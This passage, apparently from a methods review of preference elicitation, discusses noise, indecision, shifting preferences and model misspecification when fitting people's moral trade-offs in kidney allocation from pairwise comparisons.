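The simulated respondent in the same paper answers almost at random. Its utilities run from 0 to 1 and its noise scale is 10, so it chooses the best payoff over the worst only 52.5% of the time. A person who gives the same answer 80% of the time when the utility gap is 0.2 has a noise scale of about 0.1. The number of questions the simulated respondent needs is therefore a poor guide to how many a person needs. The comparisons between methods may be more useful. Requiring the fitted utility function to rise with money and show risk aversion made the estimates more efficient, which makes sense when the answers contain so little information.

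A very consistent person causes the opposite problem. If some utility function in the model class agrees strictly with every answer, the data are most probable when the noise is zero, and the weights in an ordinary logistic regression grow without limit. This can easily happen with a few dozen answers. The researcher then has to limit the weights, so the weights' overall size reflects that limit instead of the person's consistency.

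Errors can also spread when each question builds on the previous answer. In the tradeoff method, a person names an amount of money that makes two gambles equally attractive, and the next question uses that amount. Blavatskyy shows that random errors add up along the chain. Because the method fixes the utilities of the first and last amounts, the estimates in the middle of the chain are the least accurate. In a chain of six steps, the variance of the error is 1.8 times as large after the third step as after the first.

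### Repeating questions or asking new ones

A researcher who can ask sixty questions could ask sixty different ones, or ask twenty questions three times each and take the majority answer. Taking the majority of three would cut a 10% error rate to about 3%, but it does little for close calls, where errors are more common and a 40% error rate would fall only to 35%.

A researcher estimating weights in a linear model doesn't need a reliable answer to any particular question, because the fitting procedure combines all the answers. Repeating a question adds about as much information as asking a new one with the same attribute differences, but it tests the same trade-off again. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility* suggests choosing new questions about whatever the earlier ones covered least. If the model is right, such questions should usually give better weights than repeats. Plain halving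 is an exception because it can't recover from a wrong answer.

Repeating questions is more useful for measuring noise. If a model fails to predict 15% of a participant's answers, the participant may be inconsistent or the model may be wrong. Measuring how often a participant's answers to the same question differ helps separate these explanations, because it doesn't require assuming any utility function. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions at different times when 80–90% stability isn't good enough, as in organ allocation. They think a single session may be enough when people have clear preferences.

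Using a few questions to measure how often a person's repeated answers disagree makes the weight estimates only slightly less accurate. Even if 12 of the 60 questions were repeats that added no information about the weights, the weight error would rise by only about 12%, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers. However, 12 repeats give only a rough estimate of one person's disagreement rate. If the true rate is 18%, the estimate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. For 50 equally noisy participants together, the standard error is 1.6 points, so a study of this size can estimate the average ceiling fairly well but not each participant's own.

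A participant who remembers their first answer to a repeated comparison may give it again, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Leaving several days between repeats reduces this risk, but also gives their preferences more time to change.

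## When people are made to choose but cannot decide

Models of noise assume that a participant has a preference on every question, even if an error sometimes hides it. But people may be indifferent, because the options don't differ in any way that matters to them, or conflicted, because they have strong reasons to choose each one. Flanigan and Si illustrate the difference with a runaway trolley. Hardly anyone minds whether it hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich, but someone who has to choose between their mother and a thousand strangers may be unable to decide.

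Flanigan and Si distinguish indifference from conflict by adding up the reasons for each option separately. They multiply each attribute's weight by the lead one option has on that attribute, and add the result to that option's total. The person is indifferent if the two totals sum to less than some threshold, and conflicted if the sum reaches the threshold but the totals differ by less than a certain share of the sum.

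The table applies this to three pairs for the invented kidney participant, with a threshold of 1 for the total and 25% for the share.

| Pair | Reasons for the first patient | Reasons for the second | Gap | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three dependents and four years' waiting against 20 work hours | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | decided |
| One dependent against 10 work hours | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | indifferent |
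| 25 life years against three dependents, six years' waiting and 30 work hours | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 | conflicted |

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap, so it gives the first patient a 52% chance in both close pairs. If the participant has to choose, the data record only which patient they picked, just as they would for a clear preference.

This would not distort the estimated weights if undecided people actually picked the first patient 52% of the time, but it could if they chose in some other way.

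### Signs of indecision in interviews

Keswani and several co-authors interviewed 20 members of the public about kidney allocation for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). One participant had to choose between a patient who had a dependent and would live ten more years and a patient who had no dependents and would live twenty. The participant thought about what ten years would mean to a child, and said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

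Flanigan and Si went back to the transcripts and looked for statements of difficulty, self-correction, going back and forth, long hedging before an answer, and discomfort with having to choose. They found at least one of these signs in 18 of the 20 participants, and 8 participants showed signs in two or more of their three comparisons. This means that between 26 and 34 of the 60 comparisons contained at least one sign.

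These criteria are broad enough that phrases like "probably" and "I guess" could count as hedging, though people also use them about easy decisions. Asking people for their reasons also encourages them to go back and forth. The interviews therefore show that hesitation is common, but not how often people were unable to decide, or whether those who hesitated were indifferent or conflicted.

### What people do when they can flip a coin

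In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested indecision more directly by giving two groups the same 15 pairs of kidney patients, described by age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group had to choose a patient, while the other could also answer "flip a coin". The second group gave that answer 275 times out of 930, or 30%.

Discarding the coin flips did not reconstruct the forced answers, and neither did giving each patient half a vote. The majority patient on each question is the one with more votes.

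| Answers counted | Share for the majority patient |
|---|---|
| Coin available, flips discarded | 89% |
| Coin available, flips split equally | 77% |
| Forced to choose | 83% |

If the groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the answers that would have been coin flips went to the majority patient when people had to choose. So undecided people choose the majority patient more often than chance, but they answer differently from people who have made up their minds.

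On one question, 35 of 62 people preferred the coin, yet 54 of the 60 people in the forced group picked the same patient. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those 60 answers would find a utility gap of 2.2, which normally indicates a strong preference. McElfresh and colleagues describe the same pattern for two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who have to choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most flip the coin if they can.

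Participants may well think that fewer drinks are better, other things being equal, so their forced answers aren't exactly wrong. But most of them wouldn't let one drink a week decide who gets a kidney, and a forced choice can't record that.

### Reasons for not deciding

People can flip a coin for reasons other than a near-tie. McElfresh and colleagues turned several of these reasons into models, each with a utility function and a threshold. They gave 132 people 40 random pairs each, let them flip a coin instead of choosing, and set aside the 26 who never did. The table shows how many of the remaining 106 participants each model fitted best.

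| The person is undecided when | Participants |
|---|---|
| the two utilities are close | 29 |
| both patients have high utility | 22 |
| the two utilities are far apart | 11 |
| both patients have low utility | 8 |
| neither patient leads on every attribute | 0 |

A neural network, which does not explain the answers, was the best fit for another 30 people. The standard logistic model was the best fit for 5, and random answering for 1.

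The researchers had only 20 answers per person to fit each model and 20 to test it, and the models' scores were close. For a typical participant, the near-tie model gave the actual test answers a probability of about 43%, compared with 41% for the standard model and 33% for guessing. These results aren't enough to establish why any particular person flips a coin, but they make it doubtful that everyone does so for the same reason.

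McElfresh and colleagues also fitted these models to people who had no coin option. The two models based on the utility gap beat the standard one, with typical probabilities of about 63% and 58%, and the researchers concluded that indecision affects forced answers too. But these two models may have done better because they could describe more consistent people than the standard model could. Both double the utility gap in the formula for a forced answer, and the standard model could not match this with larger weights because the researchers limited every weight to between −1 and 1. One of the two also assumes that people hesitate when one patient is much better than the other, which is hard to believe of most participants.

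Two experiments outside medicine compared forced and optional choices. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, found more inconsistencies when people had to decide. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2014), in *Choice, Deferral and Consistency*, used real goods and let one group pay a small amount to put off choosing. When this group did choose, its choices were generally more consistent than those of a group that had to choose every time.

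Some of this difference is expected, because people who can skip the hardest questions have fewer chances to contradict themselves. The published version, *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), reports some evidence that the gap narrowed during the experiment, as people in the forced group learned what they preferred.

### How forced answers distort the weights

Flanigan and Si used simulated respondents to measure how far forced answers can mislead a researcher. The respondents had linear utility over five attributes, each ranging from 0 to 1. The 40 sets of true weights each summed to 1 and came from a distribution that usually puts most of the weight on one or two attributes. BALD, an active selection method, chose the questions, and the fitting procedure assumed the Bradley–Terry model. Each run continued until the estimate had almost stopped changing.

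Respondents answered as the model assumes whenever they had a clear preference. They were indifferent if the reasons on both sides added up to less than 0.25, and conflicted if the gap between the two sides was less than 25% of that total. In either case they used one of three rules: toss a coin, follow the attribute with the highest weight, or pick the option most similar to themselves.

Flanigan and Si measured weight error as the sum of the absolute errors, which has a maximum of 2. The error was 14% to 24% of that maximum under the three rules, but negligible when undecided respondents also answered as Bradley–Terry assumes. To measure regret, they used the fitted model to choose among five candidates at a time.

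| Rule for undecided respondents | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the top attribute | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the most similar option | 2.6% | 39% |

When conflicted people choose by their top attribute, their choices make it look more important than it is. Suppose a participant gives life years a weight of 0.6 and waiting time a weight of 0.4. One patient leads by 0.5 on life years and the other by 1 on waiting time, so the reasons for choosing them have strengths of 0.3 and 0.4. The second patient has the higher utility, but the participant is conflicted because the gap of 0.1 is less than a quarter of the combined strength, 0.7. The participant therefore follows life years and picks the first patient.

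This participant will keep choosing the option with more life years until the other option's advantage in waiting time is 2.5 times as large. Someone with weights of 0.71 and 0.29 who always picks the option with higher utility would switch at the same point. The wrong weights therefore fit the answers perfectly, except on pairs that hardly differ, and the researcher sees no contradiction that would reveal the error. In the simulation, the estimated weight of the top attribute was too high by 0.13 on average, and it was too high in 38 of the 40 runs.

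Respondents who favour people like themselves push the weights towards their own characteristics. A respondent with a high value on an attribute tends to pick candidates who also have a high value on it, so the model gives that attribute more weight. The weights shifted in this direction in 35 of the 40 runs. Coin tosses also produced errors, but these errors didn't favour the top attribute or the respondent's own characteristics.

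Average regret stays small because, as before, the fitted and true weights lead to different choices mostly when the options are nearly tied. The loss from a single decision can still be large. In the example with two attributes, the average loss over evenly spread differences is about 1%, but if one patient leads by 1 on waiting time and trails by 0.4 on life years, the model may pick the wrong patient, for a loss of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

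Coin tosses had the lowest average regret but a higher worst-case regret than following the top attribute. Flanigan and Si explain that a model with too much weight on the top attribute still favours something the person cares about, while random errors can favour attributes that matter little to them. This seems plausible, but 21% and 17% are fairly close for averages over 40 runs.

All these regret figures depend on the assumption that a respondent who can't decide still has true weights. Flanigan and Si use the weighted total as a convenient measure and don't claim that a conflicted person would most want the decisions that maximise it. If someone's conflict can't be resolved, it may not make sense to call the model's choice wrong.

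### Accepting "I cannot decide" as an answer

Flanigan and Si then let respondents report that they were indifferent or conflicted, and used those reports to estimate the weights. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total weight error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. The table compares this with two alternatives at the same thresholds.

| Treatment of indecision | Weight error after 100 questions | Average regret after 25 questions |
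|---|---|---|
| Respondents report it | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Respondents must choose, and answer exactly as Bradley–Terry assumes | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Respondents report it, but the researcher discards those answers | 0.34 | 1.8% |

A single "cannot decide" option worked almost as well as separate options for indifference and conflict. Forced answers did better only at the highest thresholds tested, where respondents were undecided about most things. Even then, the forced respondents resolved all their indecision exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, which people are unlikely to do.

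An undecided answer is useful because it shows that the person's weights put the two options close to a tie. Suppose patient A leads on life years by as much as patient B leads on waiting time, and the person puts weight w on life years and 1 − w on waiting time. An error-free forced choice shows only whether w is above or below 0.5. If the person cannot decide whenever the two weights differ by less than 25% of their total, an undecided answer means w is between 0.375 and 0.625. Picking A means w is above that range, and picking B means it is below. Each of these three answers narrows w down more than a forced choice would.

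Discarding the undecided answers removes the comparisons closest to a tie. The remaining choices come from people who felt sure enough to make them, so the choices no longer follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and the estimated weights may never converge to the true ones.

As with graded answers, the researcher has to know the thresholds between answers. But Flanigan and Si's method learned almost as fast when it had to estimate them along with the weights. It also did about as well when it wasn't given the exact form of the noise, although forced answers became less useful.

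### Doubts about the gains

Real people may say "I cannot decide" to avoid the effort of deciding. In the example above, a participant with a w of 0.9 who says it just to move on would lead the researcher to place w between 0.375 and 0.625. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that assuming accurate reports may be unrealistically favourable. They cite McElfresh and colleagues' participants as evidence that people will report indecision, but this evidence doesn't show how many of the coin flips came from real difficulty.

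The reasons people flip a coin also matter. For 22 of McElfresh and colleagues' participants, the best explanation for the flips was that both patients had high utility. If these people flip a coin because both patients seem deserving, a method that treats every flip as a near-tie will misestimate their weights. Others may choose to flip a coin because they think it is the fairest way to allocate a kidney, rather than because they cannot decide.

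Flanigan and Si also concede that the gains may depend on active selection. Their method selected questions to get a mix of decided and undecided answers, and random questions might produce fewer undecided answers or less useful ones. They chose active selection to make the comparison fair, because any fixed list of questions might suit one kind of answer better than another. That is a good reason for the design, but it doesn't show how much a study with random questions would gain.

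Reports of indifference have another advantage over forced answers. The simulated respondents make errors when they choose or report conflict, but they report indifference exactly when the reasons fall below the threshold. These reports therefore give the researcher error-free facts about the weights, while every forced answer contains noise. Error-free answers reduce weight error much faster than noisy ones, so this probably explains part of the difference. The test with an unknown form of noise doesn't remove this advantage, because its respondents also report indifference without error.

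### What a human trial would have to measure

A trial could randomly assign people to answer questions with or without a "cannot decide" option, and use both active and random question selection. Real people's true weights are unknown, so both groups would need to answer the same new questions at the end. The researchers could then compare how well each group's fitted models predict those answers.

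They would also have to measure how often participants misuse the option. Some questions should have an obvious answer, such as pairs in which one patient leads on every attribute, because frequent indecision there suggests a lack of effort. Dhar (1997) proposed that people put off choosing more often when the options are similarly attractive. If participants are just as undecided about easy pairs as about close ones, the method can't treat indecision as a sign of a near-tie.

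Asking people about the same pairs again, without the option to say they are undecided, would show how undecided people choose when they have to. The simulated distortions depend heavily on this, and nobody has measured how many people choose at random, go by the attribute that matters most to them, or favour someone like themselves.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) replaced the answer "Flip a coin" with others such as "Both patients are too similar", "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", which separate some of the reasons for indecision. But it tried them on language models, which decline to choose less often than people do, so the wordings still need to be tested on people.

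*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) used real rewards to distinguish indifference from indecision. Participants could select several items from a menu, and lost money if they later switched to an item they hadn't selected. Someone who was indifferent between all the items therefore had a reason to select them all. Choices between invented kidney patients carry no such reward, so a kidney trial would have to rely more on what participants say.

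Finally, offering a no-choice option might itself change what people value. In consumer research, *Rejectable Choice Sets* found that adding this option led people to judge each product more on its own and changed which attributes counted most. If the same happens with patients, the two groups in a trial would weigh attributes differently, and a difference between the fitted models wouldn't show which format measures people's values more accurately.

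## When preferences change during the questions

Many participants in a kidney study have never thought about who should get a transplant. By the fortieth question, they may have decided that life years matter more than they first supposed, or that work hours don't matter at all. Noise makes answers vary around a fixed set of weights, but here the weights themselves change. The early answers may then accurately reflect a view the participant no longer holds.

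### Are preferences reported or constructed?

Some psychologists doubt that people have ready-made preferences to report. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews experiments in which people's answers depended on how they were asked. In one, gamblers in a Las Vegas casino chose between two bets and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The safer bet had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. Yet 87% of those who chose the safer bet asked a higher price for the riskier one. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference when asked, using a strategy that depends on the question.

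A study that uses only comparison queries avoids that problem because the question format stays the same. But people may still construct their preferences gradually as they answer. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) had students compare ten unpleasant sounds in all 45 possible pairs and then rate them. The sounds differed in loudness, length and the number of points they earned. Among students who had practised by listening to similar sounds, 35% of the first nine choices contradicted the final ratings, compared with 21% of the last nine. Students who had practised on difficult trade-offs showed no significant decline in contradictions, perhaps because their preferences had already settled. If so, active selection may itself speed up the change, since it picks comparisons that are hard to decide.

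In another of their experiments, 39 students made twelve choices, each among three microwave ovens. The share of choices that contradicted their final ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Random choices would contradict the ratings about two-thirds of the time, so these preferences were far from settled. Because the ratings came last, later choices would agree with them better even if preferences were only drifting. But the students also answered faster as they went on and became more certain how much each attribute mattered, which fits the idea that their preferences were settling.

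The economist Charles Plott argued instead that people have coherent preferences all along but report them with errors in unfamiliar tasks, and that experience and incentives remove the errors (described in Sugden, 2024, *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*). *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (Braga and Starmer, 2005) examines what this would mean for elicitation. The evidence is mixed. Sugden and his colleagues found that violations of standard choice theory often persisted after repeated practice with real incentives.

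In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed 308 people the same 15 sets of lotteries five times without feedback. By the last round, 57.5% made choices that fitted a single strict ranking, nearly twice as many as in the first. Both views predict this result, because people would become more consistent whether they were discovering a preference or forming one.

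The researcher should keep the early answers if the participant's weights never changed, because those answers are noisy but still useful. If the participant formed new weights along the way, keeping the early answers biases the estimate. Suppose the weight on life years is 0.3 for the first twenty questions and 0.6 for the next forty. A model fitted to all sixty answers might estimate it at about 0.5, a weight the participant never held.

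### Simulating a change of mind

Keswani and colleagues simulated respondents who changed their weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. The respondents had linear utility and made no errors, so the change was the only complication. Some began deciding on one attribute alone, as people might to save effort. Others went from using one attribute to using all of them, or switched to entirely new weights.

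The size of such a change depends on the number of attributes. The table lists estimates of how often the old weights would give the wrong answer after the change, based on the rule for evenly spread questions.

| Change in the respondent's weights | 5 attributes | 10 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the most important attribute | 26% | 33% |
| Keep only one attribute, chosen at random | 37% | 41% |
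| Expand from the most important attribute to all | 26% | 33% |
| Switch to new random weights | 50% | 50% |

Before the change, both active methods, BALD (the Bayesian method) and the nearest-boundary rule, predicted choices better than random selection. With five attributes, BALD usually regained its lead. When respondents began choosing by their most important attribute alone after question 10, BALD overtook random selection within about ten more questions. After a switch to new random weights, it needed up to twenty. The nearest-boundary rule recovered more slowly, and when the change came later, both methods recovered slowly and incompletely.

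With ten attributes, the active methods often lost their advantage over random selection for the rest of the session after preferences changed. When respondents started using only their most important attribute after question 20 or 30, both active methods did about as well as random selection or worse at every later point up to question 50. The results were similar when respondents switched to new random weights. But when respondents kept their four most important attributes, both active methods recovered well and stayed ahead of random selection.

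The simulations cover only a single abrupt change, whereas a real participant might change gradually or go back to their earlier view.

### Questions built on outdated answers

Active selection recovers slowly from a change in preferences because it uses earlier answers to choose the next question. Plain halving can't recover at all, just as it can't recover from a wrong answer. If ten halvings have placed a weight of 0.3 between about 0.2998 and 0.3008 and the weight then changes to 0.6, the estimate rises toward 0.3008 but never goes above it.

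Random thresholds would fall between 0.3 and 0.6 about 30% of the time. On those questions the old and new weights lead to different choices, so the answers would soon contradict the old estimate.

The methods that Keswani and colleagues tested are less rigid than halving because their fitting procedure tolerates contradictions, but they still choose questions using a model fitted partly to outdated answers. If the change comes after question 30, those answers make up 60% of the data at question 50. With random selection, the model is fitted to the same mixture of old and new answers, but the choice of questions doesn't depend on the old ones. With ten attributes, the researcher also has more weights to relearn from the same number of new answers.

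Mixing some random questions into an active session would make a change in the participant's preferences easier to notice, but it would make for a slower start if those preferences turn out to be stable.

### Four hundred people over several sessions

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise*, ran a larger version of the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues to find out how much real preferences change. They offered participants five sessions of 60 comparisons each, about two days apart on average. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. The analysis covers those 404, who may be more patient than the people who left.

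The patients differed on eight attributes, including past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest, seven attributes favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two with the most trade-offs, four attributes favoured each patient.

Participants gave their less frequent answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. This is substantial, because each person saw a repeated comparison only six to ten times, and someone answering by coin toss would do so just 34–38% of the time. As in the smaller study, answers were less stable when the fitted utilities were close. They were also less stable when a participant's choices depended on many attributes.

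The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and measured how often two sessions' models agreed on 10,000 random pairs, correcting for chance. If two models agree on 85% of pairs when chance would give 50%, their score is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70. A score below 1 doesn't show that preferences changed, because two models fitted to 60 noisy answers each would differ anyway. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, which is better evidence of change, but the correlation was only −0.12, so elapsed time accounts for very little of the variation.

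Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated questions | Models from different sessions | People | How their models developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few attributes, then on fewer |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more attributes, then relied on fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Relied on many attributes throughout |
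| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Relied on many attributes, whose importance kept shifting |

The researchers describe these as different mechanisms of change, but the evidence is weaker for the last group. They measured shifting importance by adding up the squared changes from one session to the next. This total can only grow, so its strong correlation with the session number (0.74) follows from how it was calculated. The group's high total matters more, but it could mean either that people kept revising their priorities or that they answered inconsistently.

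### Prediction errors in the least stable group

Models predicted the choices of the least stable group worst. Neural networks fitted to each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, a language model trained on everyone's answers together. GPT-2 still made more errors than the individual models in all four groups, so its smaller gap doesn't make it the better method.

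Part of the 16-point gap is unavoidable, because the highest possible prediction accuracy is lower for people who contradict themselves more often. To look for change over time, Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to one session and tested it on later sessions. For three of the four training sessions, errors in the least stable group increased significantly with the number of questions since training.

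The increase was modest, though. For models trained on the first session, the regression implies that the error rate rose from about 27% after ten further questions to 31% after 240 in the least stable group, and from about 15% to 17% in the most stable group. These figures assume that the regression uses the natural logarithm. Most of the difference between the groups was there from the start, which suggests that noise or a poor model hurt prediction more than drift did. These changes took place within about two weeks, and preferences may change more over months or years.

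### Why choices can't separate learning from fatigue

The two groups that came to rely on fewer attributes may have learned what they care about, or they may have become tired or bored and stopped reading the whole table. Keswani and colleagues consider both explanations and conclude that choices alone aren't enough to distinguish between them.

Suppose a participant begins by weighing eight attributes and ends by looking only at life years. If they have decided that nothing else should count, their weight on life years is 1 and the others are 0. If they are too tired to read the other rows, their answers follow the same weights. Any set of answers is equally likely under both explanations, so more answers of the same kind can't distinguish them. Faster responses don't help either, because practice and fatigue can both speed people up. Greater consistency doesn't help because a rule that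 uses one attribute is easy to apply consistently.

A break between sessions gives some evidence about whether tiredness within a session caused the simplification. If it did, the participant should go back to using more attributes at the start of the next session, whereas a considered change should last. In the kidney study, the simplification continued across sessions about two days apart, so tiredness within a session probably isn't the whole explanation. Participants could still have lost interest in the study as a whole.

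Asking people about their reasons also helps. Participants who completed all five sessions scored the importance of each attribute. In the two groups that relied on few attributes, these scores differed most from the importance estimated from their choices, because people rated more attributes as relevant than their choices reflected. Perhaps they had simplified their decisions more than they would endorse. But the difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it didn't appear when people ranked the attributes or described their strategy in words.

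### Which preference should the model represent?

A researcher who knew a participant's weights at every moment would still have to decide which ones to use. Participants are fresh when they give their early answers and probably consider more of the information, but they are also least familiar with the task. If people form their preferences by facing trade-offs, they give their early answers before those preferences are fully formed.

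The latest answers draw on the most experience and are the natural choice for predicting what the person will do next, but they aren't necessarily closer to what the person wants. *Preference Discovery* argues that choices can settle on a stable ranking that differs from someone's underlying preferences, and that the mistake can last a lifetime. People are most likely to remain mistaken about things they rarely encounter, such as choices between kidney patients.

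Averaging all the answers makes sense if the changes are random. If a participant has changed their mind, the average may describe neither view. For example, someone who moves from strongly favouring patients with dependents to strongly disfavouring them may end up with an average weight near zero, which hides the disagreement between their earlier and later answers.

Another option is to count only the changes a person endorses on reflection. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tested this with hypothetical retirement investments. They showed students pairs of their own choices that conflicted with a principle of expected utility theory and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Students who attended both waves of the experiment revised conflicting pairs 46.0% of the time, compared with 1.9% for pairs that were already consistent. Over the two waves,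 the average inconsistency rate fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, also found that many people revise lottery choices that break rules they say they want to follow.

The researcher risks suggesting the answer. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that these methods involve some "education" or "preaching". The 1.9% figure is only partly reassuring, because students whose two choices are consistent see no hint that they ought to change them. Benjamin and colleagues tried to reduce the pressure by always letting people keep both choices.

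Reflection may not produce an answer at all. In emails published by Sugden, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that people often recognise one of their conflicting answers as closer to their "true self", such as the one they gave when they were calm and had time to think. He accepted that some dilemmas leave people dumbfounded. Sugden doubts that people's judgements about their true selves are any more stable than their other preferences. Researchers could partly test this by showing participants the conflicting answers they gave to the kidney questions on different days, asking which one they stand by, and asking again a week later.

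If reflection gives a stable answer, that answer seems the best standard for a model that makes decisions for someone. It is less suitable for predicting what people will choose without being asked to reflect.

### What the remedies assume

A simple remedy is to discard the early answers as practice. This assumes that preferences settle early, that the researcher knows roughly when, and that the later answers are better. If a participant's preferences change after question 30, discarding the first ten answers leaves twenty outdated ones in the data. If the participant was getting tired, discarding the early answers removes the best ones. Even when nothing has changed, dropping 20 of 60 equally informative answers increases the error that noise causes in the estimated weights by about 22%.

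Researchers can instead keep every answer but give recent ones more weight, which avoids choosing a cut-off. Keswani and colleagues suggest weights that are inversely proportional to the time since each answer. This is more drastic than it may sound. If ωᵢ is the weight on answer i, the answers are worth about

(ω₁ + … + ω_N)² / (ω₁² + … + ω_N²)

equally weighted ones. Suppose the latest answer gets a weight of 1, the one before it 1/2, the one before that 1/3, and so on. Sixty answers are then worth only about 13, and the weight error from noise roughly doubles. Halving the weight every twenty questions is gentler and leaves the equivalent of 45 answers. Both schemes assume that recent answers are better, so both would make a model of a tired participant worse.

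Re-asking some questions later doesn't require that assumption, but it does require that the participant not remember and repeat their first answer. It can also help separate changes in preference from noise. Suppose noise alone makes 18% of repeated answers disagree, both within a session and across sessions. If the participant's preference also changes on a tenth of the questions between sessions, disagreement across sessions rises to about 24%, while disagreement within a session stays at 18%.

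The kidney study's design allows this comparison, because each repeated question appeared twice per session, but the published stability measure pools all the repeats. A clear gap would show that preferences changed, but the researcher would still have to ask the participant whether they stand by the later answer.

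## When the model has the wrong form

More answers reduce the error from noise and help a model recover after a participant's preferences change. They don't fix misspecification, which occurs when the participant decides in a way that no model in the class can represent. The fit then converges to the best model in that class, and some error remains however many questions the researcher asks. A linear model is misspecified if the participant follows if-then rules, if the importance of one attribute depends on another, or if the participant uses information that the researcher left out.

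### Dependents who count only for young patients

Suppose the hypothetical participant in the kidney example still treats one dependent as worth two years of waiting when the patient is young, but ignores dependents when the patient is old. Two queries are then enough to produce answers that no linear model can fit.

| Both patients are | Patient A has | Patient B has | The participant picks |
|---|---|---|---|
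| young | one more dependent | waited one year longer | A |
| old | one more dependent | waited one year longer | B |

A linear model uses only the differences between the two patients, and these are the same in both queries. It therefore predicts the same choice in both and must get one wrong. Adding a weight for age doesn't help, because the patients in each pair are the same age.

The same conflict arises whenever B has waited up to two years longer. Suppose half of the pairs are young and half are old, A always has one more dependent, and B's extra wait is spread evenly between 0 and 4 years. A linear model picks A if the extra wait is below some threshold. Any threshold from 0 to 2 years gets 25% of these pairs wrong, because lowering it removes mistakes about old patients and adds equally many about young ones. If the participant answers without error, logistic regression gives a threshold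 of about 0.8 years. Even with ten thousand answers, the model would still value a dependent at about 0.8 years of waiting, which isn't the participant's view of any patient.

The best linear model also depends on which pairs the researcher shows. The threshold that makes the fewest mistakes is two years if 60% of the pairs are young, but zero if 40% are. Two researchers who both minimise mistakes could therefore study the same person and report different values, one finding that the person values a dependent as much as two years of waiting and the other that the person gives a dependent no value.

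The participant would always give the same answer if either query were repeated exactly. But the answers look like noise to anyone who sees only the differences between patients, because the participant picks A half the time when B has waited one year longer. Adding one attribute to the model, the number of dependents if the patient is young and zero otherwise, makes the participant's utility linear again.

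### Three kinds of wrong model in simulation

Keswani and colleagues fitted linear models to simulated respondents whose choices did not follow a linear model. One group used shallow decision trees, which assign utility based on a few conditions, such as whether a patient is over 50. The linear models predicted these respondents' choices less well when attributes took many values than when they were yes-or-no, probably because a straight line approximates a step poorly. With many attributes, BALD was only slightly more accurate than random selection after 30 questions. With few attributes, both active methods did about as well as random selection or worse.

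Some of the lost accuracy may come from ties. A tree with two levels of rules has at most four end points, so it gives patients at most four different utilities, and at least a quarter of random pairs tie. The paper defines responses so that the simulated respondent picks the second option in a tie. A linear model of the differences can't learn this pattern and would get about half of the ties wrong.

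Other respondents had interactions between pairs of attributes, as in the example with young patients. Accuracy fell as the number of interactions rose. Both active methods still beat random selection after 30 questions when there were few interactions relative to the number of attributes.

In the third simulation, respondents used attributes that the researcher didn't have. As more attributes were missing, accuracy fell and active selection helped less. The rule for evenly spread questions gives a rough estimate of the error that remains even with the best possible weights. The table assumes eight equally important, unrelated attributes.

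| Attributes omitted | Wrong choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 4 | 25% |

If an omitted attribute is correlated with those in the model, predictions are more accurate than they would be without the correlation, but the estimated weights are less accurate. For example, a study that omits age may attribute to dependents some of the weight that belongs to youth.

The example with young and old patients suggests why active selection loses its advantage. A researcher following the nearest-boundary rule would keep asking about extra waits close to the current threshold. The answers there depend on the patients' age, so some would raise the threshold and others would lower it. The researcher may rarely ask about waits near two years, where the participant's real trade-off for young patients lies.

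### Kagan's case against adding up

Moral philosophers have long used a form of comparison query to find out whether a factor matters. They describe two cases that differ only in that factor and ask whether one is worse. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, called these contrast arguments and challenged their underlying assumption that each factor contributes a fixed amount wherever it occurs. Keswani and colleagues summarise the article as arguing that an act's moral status isn't always the sum of its features' weights, and that the weight of one feature can depend on the others.

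Self-defence is a standard example. Harming someone usually seems much worse than failing to protect them from harm, but if that person is an attacker, the difference may matter far less, or not at all. Someone who looked only at cases of self-defence might conclude that the difference never matters.

A researcher studying kidney allocation runs the same risk. A participant's choice between two young patients who differ only in their dependents can show that dependents matter to the participant. But the researcher can apply that answer to old patients only by assuming an additive model, in which dependents carry the same weight at any age.

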